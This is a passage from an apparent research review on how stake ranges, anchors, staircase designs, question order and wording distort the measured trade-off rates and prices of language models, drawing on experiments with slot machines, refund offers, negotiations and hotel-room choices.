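Slot-machine experiments from 2023 and 2024 show that a narrow range can affect choices as well as ratings. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, gave models eight machines in four fixed pairs. The average payouts rose from $15 to $36 in steps of $3, and each pair contained two neighbours. After 20 rounds, the model had to choose between machines from different pairs. The prompt included a record of all the payouts, which gave the model enough information to pick the better machine every time.

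GPT-4 Turbo often chose a machine that had been the better of its pair over one that paid $3 more but had been the worse of its own pair. When the payouts differed by more than that, it mostly chose the higher-paying machine. Llama-2-70B showed at most a weak bias of this kind with the ordinary record. When the record also stated how much more one machine had paid than the other, the bias grew in both models, and Llama-2-70B picked a machine paying $33 over one paying $18 in only 6 of 30 runs. Asking the models to estimate each machine's expected payout before choosing removed the bias, so they could use the absolute amounts when the prompt called for it.

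A larger follow-up used four models, five tasks and 1,200 runs in March and April 2024. In it, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found that stating the comparisons raised accuracy within the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it for new pairings from 77% to 73%. They modelled the choices with a value that mixes two scales:

`v = (1 - ω) × x_abs + ω × x_rel`

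The term `x_abs` is a payout's position within the range of all payouts so far, and `x_rel` is its position within the range of the current round. The weight `ω` measures how much the current round's range matters, much like the 30% in the price-list example.

If this carried over to trade-off questions, the model could later prefer a €20 refund it had first seen beside €5 to a €25 refund it had first seen beside €50. None of the models tested is current, and it is unknown whether newer models share the bias. Reasoning models that calculate expected payoffs before they answer may well not, since that step readily removed it.

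### One stake at a time

In fresh contexts, a range distorts the estimate most simply when its largest stake is too small. Suppose a model accepts a €2 refund 10% of the time and a €10 refund 30% of the time, and the experimenter offered nothing larger. A logistic curve fits both points exactly whether it is drawn in the refund itself or in its logarithm, but the first puts the switch point at €15 and the second at €27. The experimenter can't tell from these answers which curve is right, because the two differ mainly above €10.

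*PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as booking agents, suggests that neither curve is right for all models. Among the 21 models whose choices responded to price, a curve in the price itself fitted best for ten and a curve in its logarithm for ten, with one tie. The logarithmic coefficients ranged in size from 7.02 for GPT-5.4 to 0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. If these are read as the steepness `b`, GPT-5.4 would go from choosing an option 10% of the time to choosing it 90% of the time when the price changed by a factor of 1.9. Qwen3 would need a factor of about 59,000, which is more than any realistic range of prices would cover.

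The same problem affects rates from fitted utilities. If an experimenter asked about at most 1,000 lives in each country and the fitted curves give a rate of ten to one, 1,000 lives in one country are equivalent to 10,000 in the other. The model never answered a question about that many lives, so this part of the rate depends entirely on the assumption that the curve is logarithmic.

Even a range that covers the switch point can distort it if some answers are random. The quickest way to read a price list is to count how many of its amounts the model accepts. Suppose the amounts are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and 30% of the model's answers are coin flips. Half of those flips come out as acceptances wherever the amount lies, and the estimate becomes

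`ln r(measured) = 0.7 × ln r* + 0.3 × ln M`

which is the formula for a model that is drawn towards the middle of the list. A model that has never seen the list can therefore look exactly as if it had judged every amount against it. A fitted logistic curve handles random answers differently, because they flatten its slope, and the error that remains in the switch point can go either towards the middle or away from it.

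Censored switch points cause trouble mostly when researchers average them. Cedro and colleagues reported Mixtral 8x22B's price for a one-hour delay to a food delivery as below €0.10, and its price for the painful shock as above €1,000. They gave its average price over four scenarios as €252.72, which requires counting the two censored prices as exactly €0.10 and €1,000. If the refunds had gone up to €10,000 and Mixtral had still refused the shock, the average would have been about €2,503, even with all its other choices unchanged. Mixtral has the highest average price of the six models, but it comes fourth from the bottom when Cedro and colleagues rank the models within each scenario and average the ranks. The upper limit doesn't affect the ranks as long as no other model's price exceeds it.

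When a price is censored, the experiment also gives only a lower bound on the size of an artifact. In the same experiments, Llama 3.3 70B's price for an hour's wait was €0.96 in English and above €1,000 in Chinese, at least 1,040 times as high. Gemini 2.0 Flash's price fell by at least half, from €0.20 to below €0.10, when it reasoned before answering.

In gamble experiments, the switch point is a line between acceptance and rejection on a grid of gains and losses, and the whole line can fall outside the grid. When Tak and colleagues used prompts meant to induce fear, the Qwen3 models often rejected nearly every gamble. The line then lay outside the plotted range, and the researchers had to draw a substitute. Such answers can give only a lower bound on the loss-aversion coefficient. For several models that answered without reasoning, the fitted curves implied that larger losses made a gamble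 more attractive, a problem that a wider grid would not fix.

Widening the range can itself change a model's answers if the model sees all of it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) measured loss aversion in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B with six coin-flip gambles, each pairing a $6 gain with a loss of up to $7. They calculated λ as the average of $6 divided by the smallest loss the model rejected and $6 divided by the largest loss it accepted. A model that accepts a $4 loss and rejects a $5 one gets a λ of 1.35, although any value from 1.2 to 1.5 fits its answers. If a model accepts all six gambles, we know only that its λ is at most 0.86.

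In a later experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih added losses of $8, $9 and $10 to measure such gain-seeking more finely, which lowered the bound to 0.6. But the model answered all the gambles in one session, so the longer list may also have made a $5 loss look smaller. Comparing the two versions can't test this, because the prompts also differed in the information they gave the model about human loss aversion.

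### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have varied only the range of stakes and measured a language model's switch point. The ranges used by Cedro and colleagues and by He and colleagues differ widely, but so do their prompts and models. The evidence that a visible range changes the trade-off rates of current models is therefore indirect. It consists of ratings from two models in 2026, slot-machine choices by models from 2023 and 2024, and disputed findings about people.

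An experimenter could easily test this directly by offering refunds from €1 to €100 in one condition and from €10 to €1,000 in the other, using the same amounts between €10 and €100 in both. Each range would be presented both one amount at a time in fresh contexts and as a whole list. The criticism of Walasek and Stewart shows why the shared amounts matter. In fresh contexts, the model's answers to them should agree apart from sampling noise, so any difference between the two estimated switch points must come from the fit. If the answers to the shared amounts differ between the whole lists, the model is responding to the range.

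Even a small test could detect a strong pull toward the middle of the list. If the middle had a weight of 30%, the two ranges would give switch points that differ by a factor of two. Under the assumptions used for the test of digits against number words, five runs per refund would be enough to detect a weight of about 11%, and fifty runs a weight of about 4%. Those figures assume independent answers, but answers within one list depend on each other, so the whole-list conditions would need more runs than the formula gives.

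## The first value shown

Two price lists can contain the same refunds and differ only in which refund comes first. If a model's switch point is higher when the list starts at €1,000 than when it starts at €1, the first refund may have acted as an anchor.

Psychologists usually measure anchoring with estimates of facts. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment of 1974, people saw a wheel stop at 10 or at 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65, figures that Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, uses as a benchmark for language models. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed an anchoring index, which divides the shift in the answers by the distance between the anchors:

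`index = (answer after high anchor - answer after low anchor) / (high anchor - low anchor)`

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect on the answers, and an index of 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel experiment, the index is 20/55, or 0.36.

Shifts in trade-off rates are ratios, so a rate needs a version of the index in logarithms. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses one for estimates of quantities:

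`h = [ln r(high) - ln r(low)] / [ln A(high) - ln A(low)]`

Here `A` is the anchor and `r` the answer given after it, which for our purposes is a rate. Economists would call `h` an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate for each 1% change in the anchor. The formula can also be written as

`r(high) / r(low) = (A(high) / A(low))^h`

With an elasticity of 0.2, an anchor of 1,000 gives a rate 2.5 times as high as an anchor of 10. The wheel experiment gives an elasticity of 0.31.

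The index measures how far apart the two anchored rates are, but not which is closer to the true rate. Suppose the measured rate is a weighted average of the true rate and the anchor on a logarithmic scale, with 20% of the weight on the anchor. A model whose true rate is 10 then gives 10 after the lower anchor and 25 after the higher one. A model whose true rate is 1 gives 1.6 and 4.0, both too high. The experimenter needs a third condition with no anchor to tell these cases apart.

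### Orderly prices at an arbitrary level

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in 2003 that an anchor can affect a whole set of prices. They had people write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would pay that much for various goods, and then state the most they would pay for each. People with high digits named higher prices, but the prices within each group were still orderly, with a better bottle of wine priced above an ordinary one. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the arbitrary number sets the overall level of the prices while the differences between the goods determine how the prices relate to each other.

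A model's rates could follow the same pattern. The next table shows hypothetical prices from a model that values three waits in one conversation. One questionnaire starts with an offer of €2 and another with an offer of €200. The first price has an elasticity of 0.2 with respect to the opening offer, and the model keeps its later prices in proportion to the first.

| Wait | Price after an opening offer of €2 | Price after an opening offer of €200 |
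|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | €4 | €10 |
| 2 hours | €7 | €17.50 |
| 5 hours | €15 | €37.50 |

In both questionnaires, longer waits cost more and a five-hour wait costs 3.75 times as much as a one-hour wait, so each questionnaire would pass any check of its internal consistency. The rate between money and time differs by a factor of 2.5 between the questionnaires, but the rate between one wait and another is the same because the anchor multiplies both prices equally. A common anchor could likewise change the dollar value of each life without changing the rates between lives in different countries.

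A fresh context for each question stops the first price from influencing later ones, but it does not rule out this pattern. If the question template contains a number, such as a sample answer, that number appears in every question. It could shift all the model's prices together, leaving them consistent with each other.

### Where a first value enters

| Source of the number | Example | Can it influence the model in a fresh context? |
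|---|---|---|
| Example in the instructions | "A user might accept €50" | Yes, in every question |
| Fixed option | The 60-minute wait, or 500 lives in the other option | Yes, but it is part of what the model has to weigh |
| Opening bid of a staircase | The first refund offered is €100 | No, but it can bias the estimate |
| Top row of a price list | The list starts at €1,000 | Only if the whole list is in one prompt |
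| The model's own earlier answers | It has just priced another wait at €20 | No |

The fixed option is the hardest source of anchoring to deal with, because the experimenter can't remove it. Changing the fixed option from 500 lives to 5 might change the measured rate through anchoring, or because the model's choices really give different rates for small and large numbers of lives.

A staircase is a procedure that raises or lowers the stake after each answer. Engineers use it to test the strength of materials, as *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling* (2020) describes. If a specimen survives a load, the next one gets a load one step higher, and if it fails, one step lower. The starting load has to be close to the average strength, and the step has to be between half and twice the standard deviation of the strengths. In a refund experiment, the refund replaces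 the load. For a logistic choice curve, the standard deviation is about 1.8/b on the logarithmic scale, so with `b = 2` each step should multiply or divide the refund by between 1.6 and 6. The experimenter has to choose the start and the step before knowing either the switch point or the slope.

A poorly chosen starting value can produce what looks like anchoring even when the model doesn't see that value in later questions. Suppose a model accepts every refund above €5.32 and refuses every smaller one, and a 20-question staircase changes the refund by a factor of 1.6 at each step, with each question in a fresh context. The staircase takes 11 steps to come down to the switch point from €1,000, and nine to climb past it from €0.10. Estimating the price as the geometric mean of all 20 refunds gives €24 from the high start and €2.10 from the low one. The anchoring index would be 0.27, even though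 the model applied the same threshold in both staircases. Discarding the questions asked before the staircase first changes direction brings both estimates close to €5.

A staircase can also miss the switch point after it has settled. *Simple learning models can illuminate biased results from choice titration experiments* (2013) treats the staircase as a random walk and shows that its average position can differ from the point of indifference. For example, a model might have a switch point of €5 and a steepness of `b = 2`, with a staircase that moves in steps of €1. At €8, the model accepts 72% of the time, which lowers the refund, and at €2, it refuses 86% of the time, which raises it. Both values are €3 from the switch point, but the staircase returns more reliably from below, so it spends more time above €5. Steps of equal ratio would avoid this bias, because the logistic curve is symmetric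 on the logarithmic scale.

The effect of a model's own earlier answers is less predictable. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models become more confident over five turns when their earlier answers stay in view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident, and its stated confidence on open-ended questions fell from about 87% to about 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The study measured confidence, so it doesn't show whether a price stated in one turn moves the next price closer to it. Marks and Vollberg did find that leaving earlier ratings in view changed the ratings they collected.

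### Random numbers and estimates

Valencia-Clavijo ran the wheel experiment on six small open models released between 2019 and 2024, using five questions about the share of UN members that are, for example, Asian or French-speaking. Each prompt reported an arbitrary number, such as the one a spinner had stopped on, asked whether the share was higher or lower, and then asked for an estimate. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took their probability-weighted average, rather than sampling answers.

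With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the models was 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. The shift in people was 20 points, but that figure comes from a single question, and the models differed greatly from one another. Each question was also run with both anchors raised by the same amount, between 5 and 25 points. The table shows the lowest and highest index over the ten versions, calculated from the published shifts.

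| Model | Lowest index | Highest index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | -0.11 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Falcon RW 1B | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Phi-2 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.08 | 0.19 |

On the question about Asian countries, Llama 2's estimate was 25 points higher with an anchor of 65 than with an anchor of 10, but 4 points lower with an anchor of 70 than with an anchor of 15. An index from one question and one pair of anchors is therefore weak evidence about a model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) counts 2,430 ways of testing for the same effect, by combining nine models with different system prompts, anchor distances, ways of delivering the anchor, questions and rules for outliers.

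Earlier results conflict, perhaps for this reason. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) asked for the length of a character string after showing a small anchor (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90), and found no effect. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o high and low hints before questions, and their answers consistently moved toward the hint.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 estimation questions into multiple choice, with nine options covering the range between a low and a high anchor. Before each question came a sentence about a slot machine that contained one of the anchors. They used a better control, which replaced the number with a string of X's of the same length in tokens, so the two prompts differed only in whether they contained a number. The low anchor lowered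 the average answer and the high one raised it in all four models. Adding the sizes of the two shifts gives an index of about 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Owusu and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model responsible for the effect. They compared the model's internal activity with and without the anchor and ranked the connections between components by how much they contributed to the shift. The top 5% of connections for low anchors and the top 5% for high anchors had about two thirds in common, and connections found with one anchor also accounted for most of the effect of the other. Connections found in a chat-trained model were much less useful for explaining the effect in its base version, and vice versa, especially with low anchors. A correction for anchoring that works in one version of a model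 would therefore need retesting after further training.

Two of their findings bear directly on trade-off questions. The first is a result they cite from earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, that models can resist anchors when they are confident, even if they are wrong, while unconfident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. In a trade-off question there is no correct answer to be confident about, and the closest counterpart is the steepness of the choice curve. If the high anchor gives log-odds of acceptance that are lower by `D` than those after the low anchor, then

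`h = D / (b × ln(A(high) / A(low)))`

For anchors a factor of 100 apart and `D = 1`, GPT-5.4's slope of 7.02 in PriceBench would give an index of 0.03, and Qwen3 30B-A3B's slope of 0.40 would give 0.54. If models with shallower slopes are also more easily disturbed, `D` will be larger for them and the gap between the two indices will widen.

The effect of an anchor also depended on the number of answer options. With nine options, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers moved as expected on 66% of questions, both down after the low anchor and up after the high one. With two options, this happened on only 2% of questions, and the high anchor moved the average answer down by 42% of the range. Only the untuned Llama-3.1-8B showed the expected pattern on most two-option questions. Most trade-off experiments offer exactly two options. In a price question the model writes a number, which can move towards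 the anchor, but in a choice it answers "Yes" or "No". An anchor of €500 might make a €10 refund look small and so raise the switch point, but the two-option results are a reason not to assume this.

### Stakes in a different order

An order effect can look like anchoring without any pull towards the first value. In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) had models play three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in one prompt, at stakes of 100, 200 and 400 yen. In each round, a player could keep the money or send it to the other player, who would receive double. Sending it is the cooperative choice, but each player earns more by keeping it, whatever the other does. Each of the four models answered 400 prompts, divided among four orders of the stakes.

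GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated 75% to 85% of the time in the first round and 20% to 30% of the time in the third, whichever stake came first. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro also cooperated most in the first round and least in the last. Cooperation depended mainly on the round. If the first stake had acted as an anchor, starting with 400 yen should have had a different effect from starting with 100. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model, showed at most slight effects of order.

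This position effect can look like a response to the stakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared to cooperate less as the stakes rose, as people do in the experiment that Polachek and colleagues were replicating, but when the stakes fell over the rounds, it appeared to do the opposite. A similar effect could distort a price list. If cooperation starts at 80% and ends at 25%, its log-odds fall by about 1.24 per round. Suppose a model's acceptance of refunds fell as quickly from row to row, while the refund doubled with each row. Each doubling would raise the log-odds by `b × ln 2`, so a model with `b` below about 1.8 would accept less often as the refund rose. If the experimenter reversed the list, the same model would look much more responsive to money than it is.

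### Opening prices in negotiations

Price negotiations are closer to trade-offs than factual estimates are. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over 161 items from online classified ads. The seller and the buyer each had a target price. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target. In another, the buyer also knew about the tactic. They ran each condition 322 times.

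The final price rose in all four pairings in which the same model played buyer and seller. To test the effect of reasoning, Takenami and colleagues kept the seller the same and switched the buyer to a reasoning model, from GPT-4o to o1 and from Qwen2.5 to QwQ. They measured the buyer's loss on a utility scale based on the target prices. We can convert this loss into a share of the gap between the two targets.

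| Buyer | Rise in price when the seller opens high | Rise when the buyer also knows the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% of the gap | 22% |
| o1 | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ 32B | 18% | 0% |

QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 in both conditions, but o1 did better than GPT-4o only when it was told about the tactic. Takenami and colleagues conclude that long reasoning reduces anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. In its test of six biases, the reasoning version of a model family was never less biased than its counterpart. Having the model restate the anchor before answering was the only measure that reduced anchoring in that study. It lowered the average effect on all five anchoring questions, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3. For now, there is no good reason to assume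 that a reasoning model's rates are free of anchoring.

It is also unclear how much of the higher price in the negotiations comes from the opening number. In one example, an apartment seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150. When instructed to open high, it opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300, giving an anchoring index of 1.5. Anchoring alone can't move the final price further than the opening price moved. The instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder, or the difference between the two conversations may be due to chance.

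### When the number is information

Moving towards an anchor can be a reasonable inference rather than an artifact. A buyer may sensibly pay more after seeing a high opening price, because the price could indicate what the item is worth. Similarly, a company that offers €200 for an hour's delay may expect the delay to last longer, so an assistant that asks for more after seeing the offer is using the evidence it has. An example in the instructions can also indicate what size of answer the user expects.

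The index can't distinguish the two cases. Someone who combines a first guess with an offer, weighting each by its reliability, arrives at

`ln r = (1 - h) × ln r0 + h × ln A, where h = τ² / (τ² + s²)`

Here `r0` is the first guess, `τ²` is the variance of that guess, and `s²` is the variance of the offer as an estimate of the right price, with both variances on the logarithmic scale. If `s²` is four times `τ²`, `h` is 0.2, the same elasticity that moved the rate by a factor of 2.5. We can tell whether that weight is justified only if we know where the offer came from.

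A visibly random anchor tests whether information explains the effect, because a number from a wheel or a pair of dice is unrelated to the right answer. If it moves answers as much as an informative number does, information can't be the explanation. Random numbers do influence people. Birte Englich and colleagues found in 2006 that experienced legal professionals gave longer sentences after higher random numbers. Imperatrice and colleagues recount that in one of the experiments the participants threw the dice themselves.

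Jhang ran a version of the test in late 2026 on models that included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two small or mid-sized open-weight models. The questions asked for 50 facts, and the anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. Each anchor was presented either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source. The difference between the indices for the two sources measures how much the source matters.

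For random anchors, the index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, about 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, and about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B. The two anchors differ by a factor of 2.25, so Qwen3-8B's answers differed by a factor of 2.15, and it came close to repeating the randomly generated number.

The small indices don't show that the newer models would resist an anchor on a trade-off rate. A model that can recall a fact can ignore any number it is shown, and a screening test had found that GPT-6.1 Sol could answer too many of the questions for a confirmatory test. A model has no such fact to recall when it prices an hour's wait. The result for Qwen3-8B and the slot-machine results for models of similar size do show that small models can shift their answers towards numbers that carry no information.

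No published experiment appears to have tested anchors on value trade-offs in language models, or varied the starting point of a staircase. The case that anchoring shifts trade-off rates therefore rests on results for factual estimates and negotiated prices. A direct test would place a sentence such as "A random-number generator produced the number 200" before each question about the hour's wait. A second condition would replace 200 with 2, a third would have no number, and a fourth would present 200 as the refund other companies pay. Each question would run in a fresh context. With 10% steps between refunds and a steepness of `b = 2`, the experiment could detect an elasticity of about 0.06 with five runs per refund, or about 0.02 with fifty.

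## How large the artifacts are compared with the rates

Whether an artifact is large depends on the rate it is compared with. An artifact that doubles a trade-off rate could explain all of a two-to-one rate but, on a logarithmic scale, only a tenth of a thousand-to-one rate.

The right comparison for an artifact's size is the rate's distance from parity when the question is whether a model's choices favour one group over another. An artifact as large as that distance could have produced the preference on its own.

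This works only for goods counted in the same unit, such as lives against lives. No price for an hour's wait is neutral, so a price has to be compared with something else. One option is the difference between models' rates on the same question. Another is the noise level, which is the spread in rates when a question is repeated or paraphrased.

### Eleven versions of the hour's wait

The price of €5.32 for an hour of a user's time comes from an experiment in which Cedro and colleagues asked six models eleven versions of the same question, a design that suits the last two comparisons. Their three other scenarios were a walk to a relocated appointment, a late food delivery while the shops were closed, and the painful shock.

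| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | 60 minutes hungry | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | below €0.10 | above €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

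Every model except Mixtral put a higher price on an hour without food than on an hour in the waiting room, by a factor of 3.3 to 10.8. Cedro's team compared the amounts and singled out GPT-4o as the only model that priced the walk very differently from the wait, although both take about an hour. But the ratio between those two prices is larger for Gemini (13) than for GPT-4o (4.2).

Every model, in at least one scenario, rejected or undervalued offers with no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, models often replied that the offer was suspicious. People also distrust free money, so the refusals may reflect a sensible inference about hidden drawbacks. Either way, the amount models require to accept a wait does not fall smoothly to zero as the wait gets shorter, so a rate per minute means little for very short waits.

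Llama refused refunds of exactly €10, €100 and €1,000 in questions about hunger, and DeepSeek did the same in questions about waiting. If an experimenter counted the accepted refunds to find the price, each such refusal would raise it by one 10% step, so three would raise it by about a third. The template stated every refund in euros and cents, so a round sum presumably appeared as "10 euros and 0 cents". Nobody has tested whether that odd phrase caused the refusals. When the models reasoned before answering, both kinds of refusal became rarer or disappeared.

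The waiting question has eleven versions, the original and ten variants. In one variant the user writes in the first person and asks for help with the decision. Others state the user's gender, name the kind of appointment, ask for reasoning first, or translate the prompt into French, Dutch or Chinese. First-person wording multiplied Gemini's price by 6 and DeepSeek's by 2.4. It divided GPT-4o's by 2.1, Mixtral's by 2.7 and Claude's by 1.6, and barely changed Llama's. Because the shifts differ between models, they don't cancel in comparisons. GPT-4o's price was 2.9 times DeepSeek's under the original wording, but DeepSeek's was 1.8 times GPT-4o's in the first person.

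The table below summarises the seven English versions that asked for an immediate answer. The typical factor is the exponential of the standard deviation of the log prices, calculated from the published prices. A value of 1.5 means that the price from one version typically differs from the model's average by a factor of about 1.5.

| | Lowest price | Highest price | Highest divided by lowest | Typical factor |
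|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.10 | €1.19 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.92 | €0.96 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | €2.49 | €8.90 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €2.10 | €31.98 | 15 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €6.51 | €12.60 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| All six models, original wording | €0.20 | €11.09 | 55 | 4.6 |

The typical factor between wordings, pooled over the models, is 1.8, and the typical factor between models is 4.6. On a log scale, the models are about 2.6 times as far apart as the wordings. Much of that gap is due to Gemini, which gave the lowest price of the six models in ten of the eleven versions. Without Gemini, the factor between models falls to 2.8 and the factor between wordings to 1.6. The data support the claim that Gemini priced an hour far lower than Claude did, but not a ranking of GPT-4o, Mixtral and DeepSeek.

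Not all of this spread is artifact, because naming the appointment adds information. Even the first-person version changes the task, since the model now advises a user instead of deciding for one. The gender difference is the hardest to justify, and for most models, mentioning either gender produced the effect. Claude's price fell from €11.09 to €8.87 for a female user and to €8.57 for a male user.

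Sampling noise explains little of the spread. Cedro and his co-workers resampled the answers 2,000 times and found standard deviations of about 6% of the price for GPT-4o and Claude and 11% for Mixtral. If GPT-4o's acceptance follows the logistic curve in the log of the refund, a standard deviation of 6% with five runs per refund suggests a steepness `b` of about 6. Halving the price then raises the log-odds of acceptance at a given refund by more than 4, so a refund of €5.32, accepted half the time under the original wording, would be accepted about 99% of the time in the first person.

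Llama's stability under rewording is not very reassuring, because its answers may respond to little except one digit. Its price of €0.96 lies between two neighbouring offers, €0.93 and €1.02, where the number before "euros" changes from 0 to 1. The model gave the same price for every kind of appointment and accepted a five-hour wait for roughly the same sum.

Reasoning lowered every model's price, by amounts ranging from 4% for Llama to a factor of 14 for Mixtral. Translation had the largest effects. Besides Llama's jump in Chinese, Mixtral's price rose elevenfold in French and by a factor of at least 126 in Dutch and Chinese. For the other four models, no translation moved the price by more than a factor of 3.5. The largest language effects therefore occurred in two open-weight models and should not be taken as typical. The smallest prompt change recorded was a single space, which turned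 one of Gemini's answers from acceptance to refusal at a temperature of 0.

### Hotel rooms, views and clubs

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows why the prices some models put on features are steadier than others'. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose hotel rooms for a user. Each of 240 questions offered two rooms that differed in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. They fitted a logit model to the choices and divided the weight of each feature by the weight of the price to get the extra amount the choices imply the model would pay for that feature.

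They then asked everything again with the two rooms swapped, which changes nothing about what is on offer.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B, original / swapped | GPT-4o, original / swapped | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original / swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$511 / 193 | HK$116 / 365 | HK$264 / 241 |
| Club access | HK$1,874 / 1,529 | HK$1,349 / 1,473 | HK$849 / 725 |
| Smartphone | HK$1,287 / 1,259 | HK$377 / 378 | HK$128 / 190 |

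The swap reversed the models' ranking by how much they would pay for the view, but did not change their ranking on club access. When a feature has little weight in the choices, its coefficient is small, so a small error in it causes a large proportional error in the ratio. The amount GPT-4o would pay for the view rose by a factor of 3.2 after the swap, and the view's effect on its choices was not statistically significant in the original order.

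Differences in the models' sensitivity to price explain much of the rest. By the published coefficients, one unit of log-odds corresponds to about HK$43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, HK$181 for GPT-4o and HK$484 for Llama, so the same shift in log-odds moves Llama's prices about eleven times as far as Gemini's. The paraphrase tests fit this pattern. Across three rewordings, Gemini's prices stayed close together, GPT-4o's spread further, and Llama's spread so widely that some were negative, which implies paying to avoid a harbour view. Shifts to a negative price can't be expressed as a factor, because a negative price has no logarithm.

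Describing a feature more attractively had larger effects than paraphrasing it. When the prompt added beautiful sunsets and boats belonging to famous people to the harbour view, its price nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. Cutting the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the club description roughly halved its price for all three. Both changes altered the content as well as the wording, since a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that may not. The experiment can't separate the effect of a description's length from the effect of what it describes.

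Stating prices in US dollars made less difference. Reusens and colleagues describe the results as broadly in line with those in Hong Kong dollars, apart from a few cases such as a higher club price from GPT-4o. The same price is a figure 13% as large in US dollars. Under the formula for money illusion, a model that gave equal weight to the figure and the real value would have given prices worth 2.8 times as much in US dollars. An effect that large would have shown up across the features, but a 10% weight on the figure would raise prices by 23%, which could be too little to distinguish from noise.

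Information about the user had a larger effect than all of these changes. Adding three earlier bookings in which the user had chosen the more expensive room multiplied the price of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. When the prompt said that an employer was paying and wanted the stay to be comfortable, Gemini's price for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, which is 29 times the price of the most expensive room on offer. The price should rise in that case, but this figure is extrapolated far beyond any amount in the questions. Gemini was the model least affected by rewording and most responsive to a change of circumstances.

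### Wording priced as a discount

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of wording directly in money. They offered models acting as shopping assistants two matched products, such as two pairs of headphones with the same rating. They added a sentence to one product and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point measures the sentence's effect. They tested seven text-writing models in 113,472 trials, listing each product first in half of them, and ran the same procedure on Jev, the model that returns probabilities.

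In one condition, one listing said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which is the same fact. GPT-4o chose the "keep it" product until it cost 22.3% more, about the same premium it accepted for a product described as the best-selling model with over 100,000 customers. Its premium for coffee machines exceeded 26%, the highest tested. The same wording produced a premium of 9.3% for Claude Haiku, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet, 1.6% for GPT-4o mini, and zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Jev. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the "keep it" product at more than double the price, but it barely responded to price in any condition.

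GPT-4o paid no measurable premium for two other rewordings, "25% of shoppers" over "1 in 4 shoppers" and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 over 9.6 out of 10. This result comes closest to a direct price for a change of number format, and it suggests that such changes can be harmless when the model can easily convert between the formats.

Twelve truthful rewrites of a single product description gave premiums from 2.3% to 8.0%, and rephrasing the question moved the premiums for the strongest sentences by up to 8 points. The effect of the "keep" and "return" wording on GPT-4o is much larger than either of these sources of noise.

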